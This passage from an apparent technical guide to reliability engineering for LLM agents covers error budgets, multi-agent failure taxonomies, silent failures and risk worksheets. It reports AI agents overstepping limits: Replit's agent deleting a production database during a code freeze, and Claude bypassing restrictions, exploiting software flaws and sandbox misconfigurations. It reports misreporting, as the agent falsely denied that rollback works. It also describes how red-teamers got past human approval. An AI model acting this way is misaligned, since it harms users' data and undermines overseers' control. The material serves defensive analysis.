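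Honeycomb is right, though, that no test set would have covered everything its users did. Nobody at the company had thought to test a bare trace ID (a string of letters and digits), but when some users pasted one in, the model correctly guessed that they wanted to see that trace. Nor had anyone thought to test formulas from a different part of the product, which other users pasted in and got working queries from.

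Honeycomb also found that 26.5% of new teams that used Query Assistant were still writing queries by hand in the sixth week, compared with 4.5% of those that didn't use it. Teams that try new features are probably more motivated to begin with, so not all of the difference can be attributed to the feature. The measure also takes six weeks, which is too slow to detect a bad release.

### Choosing a target

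Honeycomb based its 75% target on how well the feature already worked when employees used it and how much harm an error would do, given that the feature wasn't critical. A team can work out both in more detail.

To find the baseline, the team runs the system on real requests and counts the successes. If 320 out of 400 succeed, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. The system will then probably meet a target of 75%, so missing it would be a sign that something has changed. Confirming a much higher rate takes more data. If a system succeeds 99.9% of the time, a sample of 400 will probably contain no failures.

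The lowest acceptable success rate depends on how much harm an error does. If a success saves the user time b and a failure wastes time c, the feature is worth using when its success rate is above c/(b + c). If a good query saves a minute and a failed one wastes ten seconds, the threshold is 10/70, or about 14%. But if a failure is a chart that misleads an engineer for ten minutes, the threshold is 600/660, or about 91%. The same success rate could therefore be well above the threshold for errors that users notice and below it for errors that they don't.

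Honeycomb had designed the feature to limit the harm from errors. According to Honeycomb, everything it did with the model's output was non-destructive and could be undone, no one got paged because of it, and the model had no connection to the company's databases. When a query failed, users could still build one by hand.

If the baseline is above the lowest acceptable rate, the team can set the target a little below the baseline, but it has to keep raising the target as the system improves. Once 95% of requests succeed, a target still at 80% would let the failure rate quadruple before the budget ran out. If the baseline is below the acceptable rate, the team should improve the system, make its errors less harmful or delay the release, because lowering the target to match the baseline would only hide the problem.

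### Failure budgets by risk class

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) proposes starting from the harm and ignoring the baseline. Before choosing a model, a company would work with its lawyers and compliance staff to assign each use to a risk class. Each class has a cap, B, on failures per 1,000 requests.

| Risk class | Cap per 1,000 requests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
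| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service chatbots, product recommendations |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Internal search, document summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes, research assistants |

More serious failures count for more. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. If W is the weighted total and N is the number of requests, the share of the budget used is:

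U = W ÷ (N/1,000) ÷ B × 100%

The system is healthy when it has used less than 50% of its error budget. Its use is elevated from 50% to 80%, it gets a warning from 80% to 100%, and it has breached the budget above 100%.

Bajaj's example is a lender whose credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month, with one critical failure and one high-severity failure. The weighted total is 3 + 2 = 5, which is 0.05 per 1,000 requests. The cap is 1, so the lender has used 5% of its budget and the system is healthy. (The paper gives 50% and a warning, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

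The correct result makes the scheme look rather lenient. With 100,000 requests, the lender can have 100 weighted failures a month, so it could make 33 critical errors in credit decisions and stay within its budget. This is partly because a critical failure counts for only six times as much as a trivial one.

The caps can be strict for less risky products. Honeycomb's original target allowed 250 failures per 1,000 requests. Even if all of them were low severity, they would count as 125 weighted failures, which is over the cap for an experiment. Under the same assumption, Query Assistant's 2025 error rate of 3% to 5% would be three to five times the cap for a customer-facing product. It seems unlikely that Honeycomb should have withdrawn a feature whose visible errors delayed users by a few seconds.

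Bajaj says that the caps reflect regulated practice, and that a 0.1% rate of undetected failures is consistent with the Basel requirements on model risk in banking and with a UK consumer protection rule. But the paper doesn't show how any of the four numbers follows from a regulation, and for the Basel requirements it cites a different law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The order of the classes is sensible, but the numbers appear to be Bajaj's choice. A company could use the same classes and set its own caps based on the harm its errors would do.

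The formula also counts only the failures that someone notices. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from public sources and classified 19 as silent because people found out only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Publicly reported incidents aren't a representative sample, so the true share could be different. But a team that notices only half of its failures has used 120% of its budget when it reports using 60%.

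### Objectives for speed and availability

Other companies have since described objectives for language models with much higher targets, but for things that are easier to measure. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025) gives objectives for Bloomberg's AI platform, which passes requests to models on its own servers and at outside suppliers. The first is that more than 99.9% of requests complete without a server error. The second is that 99.9% of responses begin within 500 milliseconds, measured over a rolling day.

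Neither objective covers whether the answer is right. Griffith and Furino list the correctness of the model's output as a key issue and mention models that judge other models, but they give no target for correctness. They say their dashboards are demonstrations, so the talk isn't evidence that Bloomberg meets its objectives.

A platform team has good reason to set objectives only for speed and availability. It serves many applications, and correctness means something very different for a news summary than for a data query. The teams that build the applications are better placed to define correctness, but they then need their own objectives for it, or no team will have an error budget for wrong answers.

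Honeycomb's objectives for its agent interface were similar. Kerr told Stytch about one of them, that 95% of calls other than queries should finish within 500 milliseconds, which the service was narrowly missing. *Observability for LLMs* (2026), a talk at the reliability engineering conference SREcon, describes a team that began by tracking request rates, latency, errors and machine load. Those numbers looked healthy while the quality of the answers was inconsistent. The team found that it had not been measuring the model's use of tools or the quality of its output, among other things.

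## A catalogue of failures drawn from 1,600 agent runs

Honeycomb's engineers could often see what had gone wrong by reading one reply from the model, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and an error can appear long after the mistake that caused it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,600 traces of systems in which several agents divide up a task and send each other messages, to find out what usually goes wrong. In one of these systems, ChatDev, language models play the executives, programmers and reviewers of a small software company. The result was MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a catalogue of 14 failure modes that many later studies use as a starting point.

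### How the researchers made it

The traces came from seven frameworks, the software packages that run teams of agents. Six experts began with 150 traces from five of the frameworks. A trace averaged over 15,000 lines of text. The experts used grounded theory, a method from sociology for building categories from the data instead of starting with a list. They noted in their own words what went wrong in each run, merged notes that described the same problem, and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces.

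They then checked whether different people would apply the categories in the same way. Three of them independently labeled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and rewrote unclear definitions. After three rounds of this, each with new traces, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.88. This statistic measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

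An example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) shows why the correction matters. Two graders judge 100 outputs. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree about the other 10, so they agree 90% of the time. But each grader passes 90 of the 100, and two graders who passed 90% of outputs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, on average. Kappa is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

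A kappa of 0.88 is therefore high, although it comes from a handful of traces labeled by people who had just worked out the definitions together.

Labeling 1,600 traces by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers gave the definitions and some labeled examples to a language model, OpenAI's o1. It matched the experts on 94% of decisions about whether a given mode was present. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and they had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. These figures imply that the experts marked a mode as present in only about 16% of decisions, so a model that never reported a failure would have matched them about 84% of the time. The kappa between model and experts was 0.77. On two frameworks and two benchmarks not used to build the catalogue, agreement was 0.79.

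Identifying which mistake made a run fail is harder than detecting whether a kind of mistake occurs somewhere in it. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name the type of failure responsible. Without special software to help, the best model, GPT-5.1, was right only 18.15% of the time. That model is a year old and newer ones may do much better, but a model that labels traces well may not be able to diagnose them.

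### The 14 modes and their shares

The percentages below are shares of all the failure labels. One run can have several labels.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
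| | Loss of conversation history | An agent forgets recent messages | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A discussion restarts for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
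| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 0.9% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what a colleague told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what it reasoned it should | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
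| | Incorrect verification | A check gives the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

One trace shows how these modes combine. A supervisor agent needed contact information from a simulated phone app and told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor (information withholding). When the login failed, the supervisor didn't ask what format the username should have (failure to ask for clarification). The two went back and forth over failed logins until the task failed.

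Either agent could have rescued the run with one sentence. The failure in this trace began with the rarest mode in the table, which is a reason not to rank modes by share alone. A better ranking would also consider severity and ease of detection, as the case of a deleted production database will show.

### Changing the prompts and the structure

Cemri and colleagues used the catalogue to modify two of the systems without changing the underlying model. In ChatDev, some agents had been ending discussions before dealing with every requirement, so the researchers first rewrote the prompts to let only the senior agent in a discussion end it. In a separate experiment, they changed the system's structure so that work went back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it had passed review.

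They made similar changes to a math system built on the AG2 framework. The new prompt had a section on checking the answer. The new structure had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

| Tasks solved | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming projects | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
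| AG2, 200 math problems, GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2, 200 math problems, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

All the changes helped at least a little, which supports the view that some of these failures came from the system's design and not only from the model. But the largest gain is the least certain, because the percentages for the 32 projects correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes, and a difference of five could be luck. ChatDev still failed at most of the projects. The experiment doesn't show that the catalogue was necessary, because no comparison group of engineers tried to improve the same systems without it.

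### Failures outside the agents

Agents' tools break more often in real use than in benchmarks. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) covers 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. It sorts them into 65 types and records whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible.

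Responsibility needs a separate label because failures with similar error messages can need different repairs. When a tool call fails, the agent may have invented an argument that the tool doesn't accept, or sent a valid request to a service that was down. Or the tool may have returned garbled data that the agent should have checked. In a sample of 50 episodes, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of those 17 failures had outside causes, and all ten had fixes outside the agent. The other seven were agent failures, and programmers fixed four of them in the agent itself.

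Each of the 14 modes in MAST corresponds to at least one of the 65 types. Both catalogues include agents that lose track of the context or keep repeating a step, and the type that Li and colleagues call "plan-execution mismatch" is close to MAST's mismatch of reasoning and action. But about 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the literature records belong to types with no counterpart in MAST, many of them involving broken tools and services. MAST, however, has finer categories for how agents communicate.

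The shares differ even where the categories match. Mismatch between reasoning and action accounts for 13.2% of the labels in MAST, while plan-execution mismatch accounts for 4.3% of the literature records and 1.0% of the GitHub episodes.

Some failure modes are also impossible in certain kinds of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context and work for different people. Three of MAST's modes, including step repetition, the most common, don't arise there because they presuppose a shared process. Such systems also have new failure modes, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could have helped.

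### Failures that reported success

The runs in MAST were attempts at benchmark tasks, and the GitHub episodes are failures that somebody reported, so neither source is good at revealing failures that nobody notices. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 such failures in a single system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results by chat message. In each incident, the system failed for between 13 hours and 60 days while all automated indicators showed it as healthy.

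In the most striking case, a nightly job used a language model to summarize about 290 notes. A malformed character in one note truncated a request, and the server returned an error. The job wrote its error messages to the same output stream as its results, so the next step stored lines like "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if they were summaries. A second model call, told to find themes across the summaries, turned the errors into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No such crisis existed, but the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single redirection operator that sent the error messages elsewhere.

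Wu calls this behavior "fail-plausible" because the system converts an error into believable false content. Ordinary code can do this too. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, the backup code sent out leftover headings as the review, and the status file recorded the call as a success.

The system had 827 automated checks meant to catch problems like these, but 67 of them did nothing for months. Their code was stored under a different field name from the one the checking program read, so the program ran an empty string, got no error and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed. An engineer filling in a failure-mode worksheet would have listed all 67 as means of detection.

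In the 60-day failure, the operating system had been blocking a backup. The problem took weeks to diagnose, partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools. Their empty output was recorded as normal.

Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure caught by a test would not have counted as silent. A more informative review of the first 15 incidents showed that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, though they might have given partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

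The incidents all come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, investigated and classified them without independent annotators, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. But the 67 empty checks don't depend on anyone's judgment, and nothing about them is specific to a personal assistant.

### What the percentages can support

A table of shares shows how failures divide among failure modes, though people often read it as showing how often each mode occurs. To work that out, a team needs the number of runs as well as the number of failures. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) gives both for a small experiment with a coding agent. The agent failed in 32 of 87 runs, and in 18 of those 32 it had reached its limit on attempts without making progress. That is 56% of the failures but 21% of the runs. Neither figure would apply to another agent, because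 the researchers deliberately set the limit as low as one attempt in some runs.

The MAST researchers know how many runs they collected, so they report rates per run as well as shares. The GitHub collection can't provide rates per run, because nobody knows how many agent runs took place in its 229 code repositories, and most runs that went well left no record there. Li and colleagues warn against reading their shares as estimates of how common each failure is.

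Public bug reports are also a biased sample of failures. Failures of outside tools and services make up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but 2.8% of the literature records, while planning failures make up 0.7% on GitHub and 8.1% in the literature. A programmer whose agent can't reach a service sees an error message and can report it. An agent that plans poorly may produce a mediocre result that nobody reports. A researcher studying planning, however, will look for poor plans. Li and colleagues found that the contrast held up when they reweighted the repositories or left out the largest, but they can't tell how much of it comes from reporting habits.

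Shares of failures can mislead even within one system. Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, 60 times because of a bad plan and 40 times because of a tool. A better model cuts planning failures to 10 and tool failures to 20. Tool failures now happen half as often, but their share of all failures has risen from 40% to 67%.

MAST's percentages are probably out of date because they came largely from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. They also depend on the framework. Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT, another simulated software company, had at least 60% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but more in verification. The list of failure modes will probably stay useful for longer than the percentages. When Li and colleagues tested their own list on 69 failures from later papers, 68 fitted an existing type.

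A team also needs to look at successful runs, because they contain mistakes too. The length of a run can be a misleading warning sign. Long runs of coding agents fail more often than short ones, but *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which this relationship reversed once they controlled for task difficulty.

### Making a catalogue from a team's own traces

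Since published shares don't transfer, a team has to label its own runs to learn its failure rates. It can label more of the failed runs than the successful ones if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs failed. The team reads all 100 and a random 100 of the 900 successes, and finds that the agent skipped a required check in 30 of the failures and 5 of the successes. Each success in the sample represents nine, so the team estimates that the agent skipped the check in 30 + 45, or 75, of the 1,000 runs, and that more than half of those runs appeared to go well.

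Jarmak recommends starting with free-form notes on the first thing that went wrong in each run, then grouping the notes into five to ten themes. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, uses language models for much of this process. One model call finds and describes the earliest clear mistake, people help group the descriptions into categories with written criteria, and another call assigns each mistake to a category.

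Bi and colleagues look for the mistake that best explains the bad outcome. This isn't always the earliest one because, as they point out, capable agents often repair their early errors. If the team can restart a run from a given step, it can correct that step and see whether the run now succeeds.

Ordinary code can do much of the labeling. *LoLBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on large software projects, uses fixed rules to flag evidence of 18 of its 24 failure modes and a language model for the six that require interpretation. The model must cite steps in the trace and isn't told whether the run succeeded. Withholding the outcome is sensible because a judge that knows a run failed is likely to find something to blame. The model may still miss the same mistakes as the agent, a problem of correlated errors that comes up again with the million-step puzzle.

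Before relying on the labels, the team should check them on traces that it didn't use to write the definitions. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which builds a separate catalogue for each system, accepts a catalogue only if independent annotators apply it consistently to such traces. A small check leaves some doubt even if it finds no errors. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), people re-labeled 50 failures and agreed with the model's labels on all 50, but the model could still be wrong about 6% of the time.

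### Turning the catalogue into tests

The team can recreate the situation in each catalogue entry as a test. For the phone login, the team could build a fake phone service that accepts only phone numbers and give the supervisor agent an email address. The system passes if the agents find the right username or report what is missing. For the invented crisis, the team could replace the notes with error messages and require the digest to report that its data is missing. The team should run each case several times, as with any test of a language model.

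Bi and colleagues made a larger collection by taking runs that had succeeded, injecting a fault into each one, such as a repeated step or an early stop, and making sure that the task then failed. Because they had chosen the fault, they knew the right diagnosis, so the collection can be used to test a tool that labels traces. It is less suitable for estimating how often an agent fails, because the faults are artificial.

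Checks also need testing. Wu now requires anyone who adds a check to introduce the fault it is meant to catch, confirm that the check catches it, and then remove the fault. Wu also tested the whole system with 16 kinds of deliberate fault, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu had added new checks for the blind spots.

None of this would have helped much with the original 15 incidents, most of which involved a kind of problem that no check was designed to catch. Wu therefore sets aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's messages as a user would, without doing any programming. Wu reports that this still finds more silent failures than the automated checks do.

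## A coding agent that deleted a production database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software. The user soon noticed, whereas Wu's failures went unnoticed for hours or weeks. The deletion would hardly have affected an error budget, which counts a deleted database the same as a misplaced button. Failure mode and effects analysis is meant to catch what such a count misses, but the most common way of scoring the worksheet could have missed the deletion too.

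### The deletion and the recovery

Replit's customers build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. He blogged about the service on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

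Warning signs preceded the deletion. Tom's Hardware describes early complaints about unauthorized changes, overwritten code and made-up data, although Lemkin still sounded positive at the end of the eighth day. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, which says the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion.

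The deleted database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). When he asked what had happened, the agent said it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when its queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025).

The explanation about panic deserves little weight. A model generates a plausible explanation of its own behavior in the same way as any other text, and this agent was wrong about something much easier to check when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that returns the whole app, including the database, to an earlier checkpoint.

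Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but the data survived. Fortune reports that he recovered it manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, says that Replit did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to Dhaka Stream.

SFist also reports that Lemkin accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up the deletion. Some of the invented data can't have been a cover-up, because complaints about it began before the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware.

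Masad confirmed that an agent working in the development environment, where developers try out changes, had deleted data from the production database, which customers use. He called this "unacceptable" and said Replit was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases, improving rollback and building a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Lemkin later told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that he should have challenged the agent's statements.

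### A worksheet for the incident

The worksheet below scores the deletion, the false statement about recovery and, for comparison, a hypothetical formatting fault. The scores are illustrative, and a high detection rating again means the failure is easy to miss.

| | Deletion | False statement | Formatting fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Change the app as the user asks | Tell the user what can be undone | Lay out pages correctly |
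| Failure mode | Deletes live records during a freeze | Says a rollback won't work when it will | Puts a column in the wrong place |
| Cause | Agent in development can write to the production database | Model answers without checking | Model writes faulty layout code |
| Effect | Customer loses its data | User gives up on data that still exists | Page looks untidy |
| Existing control | Instruction to ask first; backups | Published documentation | User looks at the page |
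| Severity | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Detection | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 60 | 168 | 72 |
| New control | Separate databases; no permission to delete live data | Restore button and backup status shown by ordinary software | Automatic layout check |

The false statement ranks first, which is defensible because it could have made a temporary loss permanent. But the deletion ranks last, so a team that worked down the list would fix the misplaced column before it stopped the agent from deleting a customer's data.

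Multiplying the ratings gives misleading scores because the ratings are positions on a scale, not amounts. Suppose that deleting the database costs $500,000 and happens in one session out of 100,000, while misplacing a column costs $1 and happens in one session out of ten. The deletion is 500,000 times as expensive, but its severity rating is only five times as high. Deletions therefore get the lower score, even though they cost an average of $5 per session, 50 times the 10 cents for misplaced columns.

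The detection rating is also a problem because it can mean two things. The deletion gets a 3 because anyone would notice a missing database, but by then the data is gone. If the rating means the chance of catching the command before it runs, the deletion should get a 9 or 10, which raises its risk priority number to 180 or 200. The second meaning is much more useful for actions like this one, because an agent can run a destructive command within seconds of writing it.

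The simplest remedy is to sort by severity first. The team requires a control for every failure mode above a set severity, such as 9, however rare it is. It uses occurrence and detection only to order failure modes of similar severity. The deletion then ranks first and the formatting fault last.

An agent that can run any command can do almost any kind of damage, so an honest analyst will give a 10 to many of its failure modes, and the ranking will no longer separate them. The worksheet is still useful in that case because it shows that the agent has too many permissions.

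### The risk formula and rare disasters

A team that has real frequencies and costs can replace the ratings with a formula. Pan and colleagues use the same one as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who take it from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick:

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A violation is a breach of a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations. Risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur. If an agent commits a violation in 2% of tasks and the average severity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk is 0.01.

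The formula avoids the arithmetic problem of the risk priority number only if the severities are realistic. Rabanser and colleagues count a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore has the same risk, 0.01, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Few customers would consider an agent that deletes a database in 1% of tasks equivalent to one that breaks a minor rule in 4%.

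Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a disaster. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, so an agent can't make up for dangerous behavior by being consistent or well calibrated. They also cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Even with realistic severities, the formula is hard to apply to rare events. Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most are benign and a few are catastrophic. If a catastrophe happens once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 test runs won't include one. The team would then calculate the average severity from benign failures alone.

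A clean test result doesn't prove much either. If 1,000 independent runs produce no deletions, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At $500,000 per deletion, that allows an average loss of up to $1,500 per task. To get the limit down to one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 runs without a deletion, which usually costs more than removing the agent's ability to delete the data.

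### Failure catalogues for agents

Pan and colleagues adapt the worksheet into AI-FMEA, which sorts failures into four levels. The third column of this table applies those levels to Replit.

| Level | What goes wrong | In the Replit incident | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | A wrong prediction or an unsupported statement | The agent says a rollback won't work | Source checks, drift monitoring |
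| 2. Operational loop | The agent skips a check, retries endlessly or fails to stop | The agent keeps working during the freeze | Validators, rollback, escalation to a person |
| 3. Agentic conduct | An action breaks rules on authorization, honesty, privacy or safety | The agent deletes records without approval | Narrow permissions, independent gates, kill switches |
| 4. Network and governance | Agents mislead each other, or the arrangements for overseeing them are weak | The platform lets an agent in development reach production data | Independent verification, circuit breakers |

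One incident can span all four levels, which is a good reason to use them all. A team that stops at the first will conclude that it needs a better model. A better model might have told Lemkin the truth about rollback, but it would still have had access to the production database.

The AI-FMEA lists 12 failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls. The row for unsafe actions closely matches the Replit incident. Its causes include excess permissions, a mistaken target and a lack of rollback, and its warning signs include an attempted destructive call. The controls are least privilege (giving the agent only the access its task requires), confirmation, rollback and an independent gate. The gate is software that checks each action before it takes effect, and the agent can't switch it off. Google uses this kind of gate for its operations agents.

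Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. They don't rate the severity of any of the 12 failure modes, so a team has to judge that itself. They also concede that nobody has measured how much such controls reduce failures in practice.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group of security testers, had published a longer catalogue, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues interviewed outside developers and carried out a failure mode and effects analysis of existing and expected agents. They identified 27 failure modes and classified each as a security or safety problem, and as either new to agents or already familiar from other AI systems. This catalogue was largely a forecast, whereas MAST was based on traces of runs.

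Judging by their names, at least three of the 27 failure modes fit the Replit incident: excessive agency, incorrect permissions and insufficient isolation. Bryan and colleagues class all three as security failures, which they define as a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. That may surprise a product team, because nobody attacked Replit. If a company assigns the security rows to specialists who look only for attackers, neither they nor the product team may examine the risk of an agent destroying data by accident.

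Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of testing deployed agents and adds seven modes to the first version, including attacks through plug-ins and through images on an agent's screen. The testers succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. Sometimes they relied on consent fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop reading them. In other cases they split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. These were deliberate attacks, so the results don't show how often approval fails by accident, but a tired user can also approve a bad command when no attacker is involved.

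### Controls that lower severity

An instruction such as "don't change anything during the freeze" can only make violations less frequent. Suppose an agent handles 500,000 sessions a year and deletes the live database in one of every 10,000, which is 50 deletions a year. If a better instruction prevents 90% of them, five customers still lose their live data. If Replit instead separates test databases from live ones, the agent may still delete 50 databases, but they contain test data.

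The risk priority number does not reflect this difference. If a better instruction lowers the occurrence rating from 2 to 1, the deletion's score halves from 60 to 30, but the worst outcome is as bad as before.

Separate environments and narrow permissions lower severity by limiting what the agent can reach. An agent that can read customer records but not delete them can still leak or misread them, so the analyst has to reassess severity for each remaining permission. The team also has to check for ways around these limits, such as a stored password with wider access.

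Reversible actions lower the severity of a failure if someone knows how to undo the damage and does so. Replit had a rollback feature, but its agent said it would not work. A restore button showing the time of the last backup would have helped more than another instruction to be truthful, because the information would have come from ordinary software instead of the agent. The agent must also have no permission to delete the backups.

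Replit's rollback also discards every change made after the checkpoint, so a company that restores yesterday's database loses today's orders. Rollback can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

A planning-only mode is a narrow permission if the platform removes every tool that can change the app. If the mode only adds an instruction to plan, the agent could ignore it, as Lemkin's agent had already ignored similar instructions.

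Human approval mostly lowers the frequency of failures, but its design matters a lot. Lemkin had asked the agent to seek approval, but apparently it was up to the agent to do so. Microsoft recommends that software trigger the request every time and describe the action from the command itself, not from the agent's summary. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage. This should also reduce consent fatigue, because people get fewer requests about harmless steps.

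### When the failure helps complete the task

Deleting the database served no obvious purpose for Replit's agent. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes incidents at the company that followed a different pattern. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

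The report groups the cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than incidents it reported in July and September.

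In its September account of those earlier incidents, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which Anthropic called recklessness, and it tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. The second problem is especially hard to address with instructions, because a rule against touching real systems does little good if the agent wrongly concludes that it is working in a simulation.

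These failures are purposeful in the limited sense that the unwanted action helps complete the task, which doesn't require malice or any particular view of what goes on inside a model. Most failure-mode worksheets assume that a part fails in the same way whatever engineers change elsewhere. These failures undermine that assumption because an agent may work around a barrier. For example, if a website blocks an agent's first route to some data, the agent may try another.

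A restriction can be much less effective against an agent that keeps trying different approaches than against one that makes a single mistaken attempt. Suppose a restriction lets through one attempt in 100. The single mistaken attempt gets through 1% of the time, while an agent that makes 50 independent attempts gets through 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, of the time. Adding a second restriction of the same quality reduces the chance for the single mistake to 0.01%. If the persistent agent can work on the two restrictions one after the other, with 50 attempts at each, it still gets past both about 16% of the time.

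For a fixed agent and a fixed set of restrictions, the workarounds can be described by a conditional frequency, the share of tasks involving a restriction in which the agent works around it. But the worksheet is meant to help a team choose new controls, and each new control changes the routes that the agent will try. An occurrence rating from before the change may therefore be of little use afterwards.

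The analyst can adapt the worksheet by giving each harm, such as "obtains data without permission", its own row and listing the routes to it underneath. The rating then falls only when every route is closed. For each restriction, the analyst should also ask what the agent would gain by getting around it. Restrictions that keep the agent from finishing its task need the most attention.

Tests also have to put obstacles in the agent's way, or the measured rate of workarounds will be zero. A better test blocks a tool or a file that the task seems to need, and counts the run as a success if the agent stops and reports the problem, because scoring only finished tasks would reward the workaround.

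A blocked attempt is also a useful warning. In the example above, ending the task after the first blocked attempt would bring the persistent agent's chance of success back to 1%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard. When a classifier flags an aggressive attempt to probe or escape a test environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

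Limits on what an agent can access are more reliable than instructions here because they don't depend on the agent choosing to stop, but they must be set up correctly. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests, it found that models had exploited configuration mistakes in sandboxes (closed-off environments for running a model safely), although none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Random faults would rarely expose such a mistake, so a team that relies on a sandbox should have someone look for gaps before an agent finds them.

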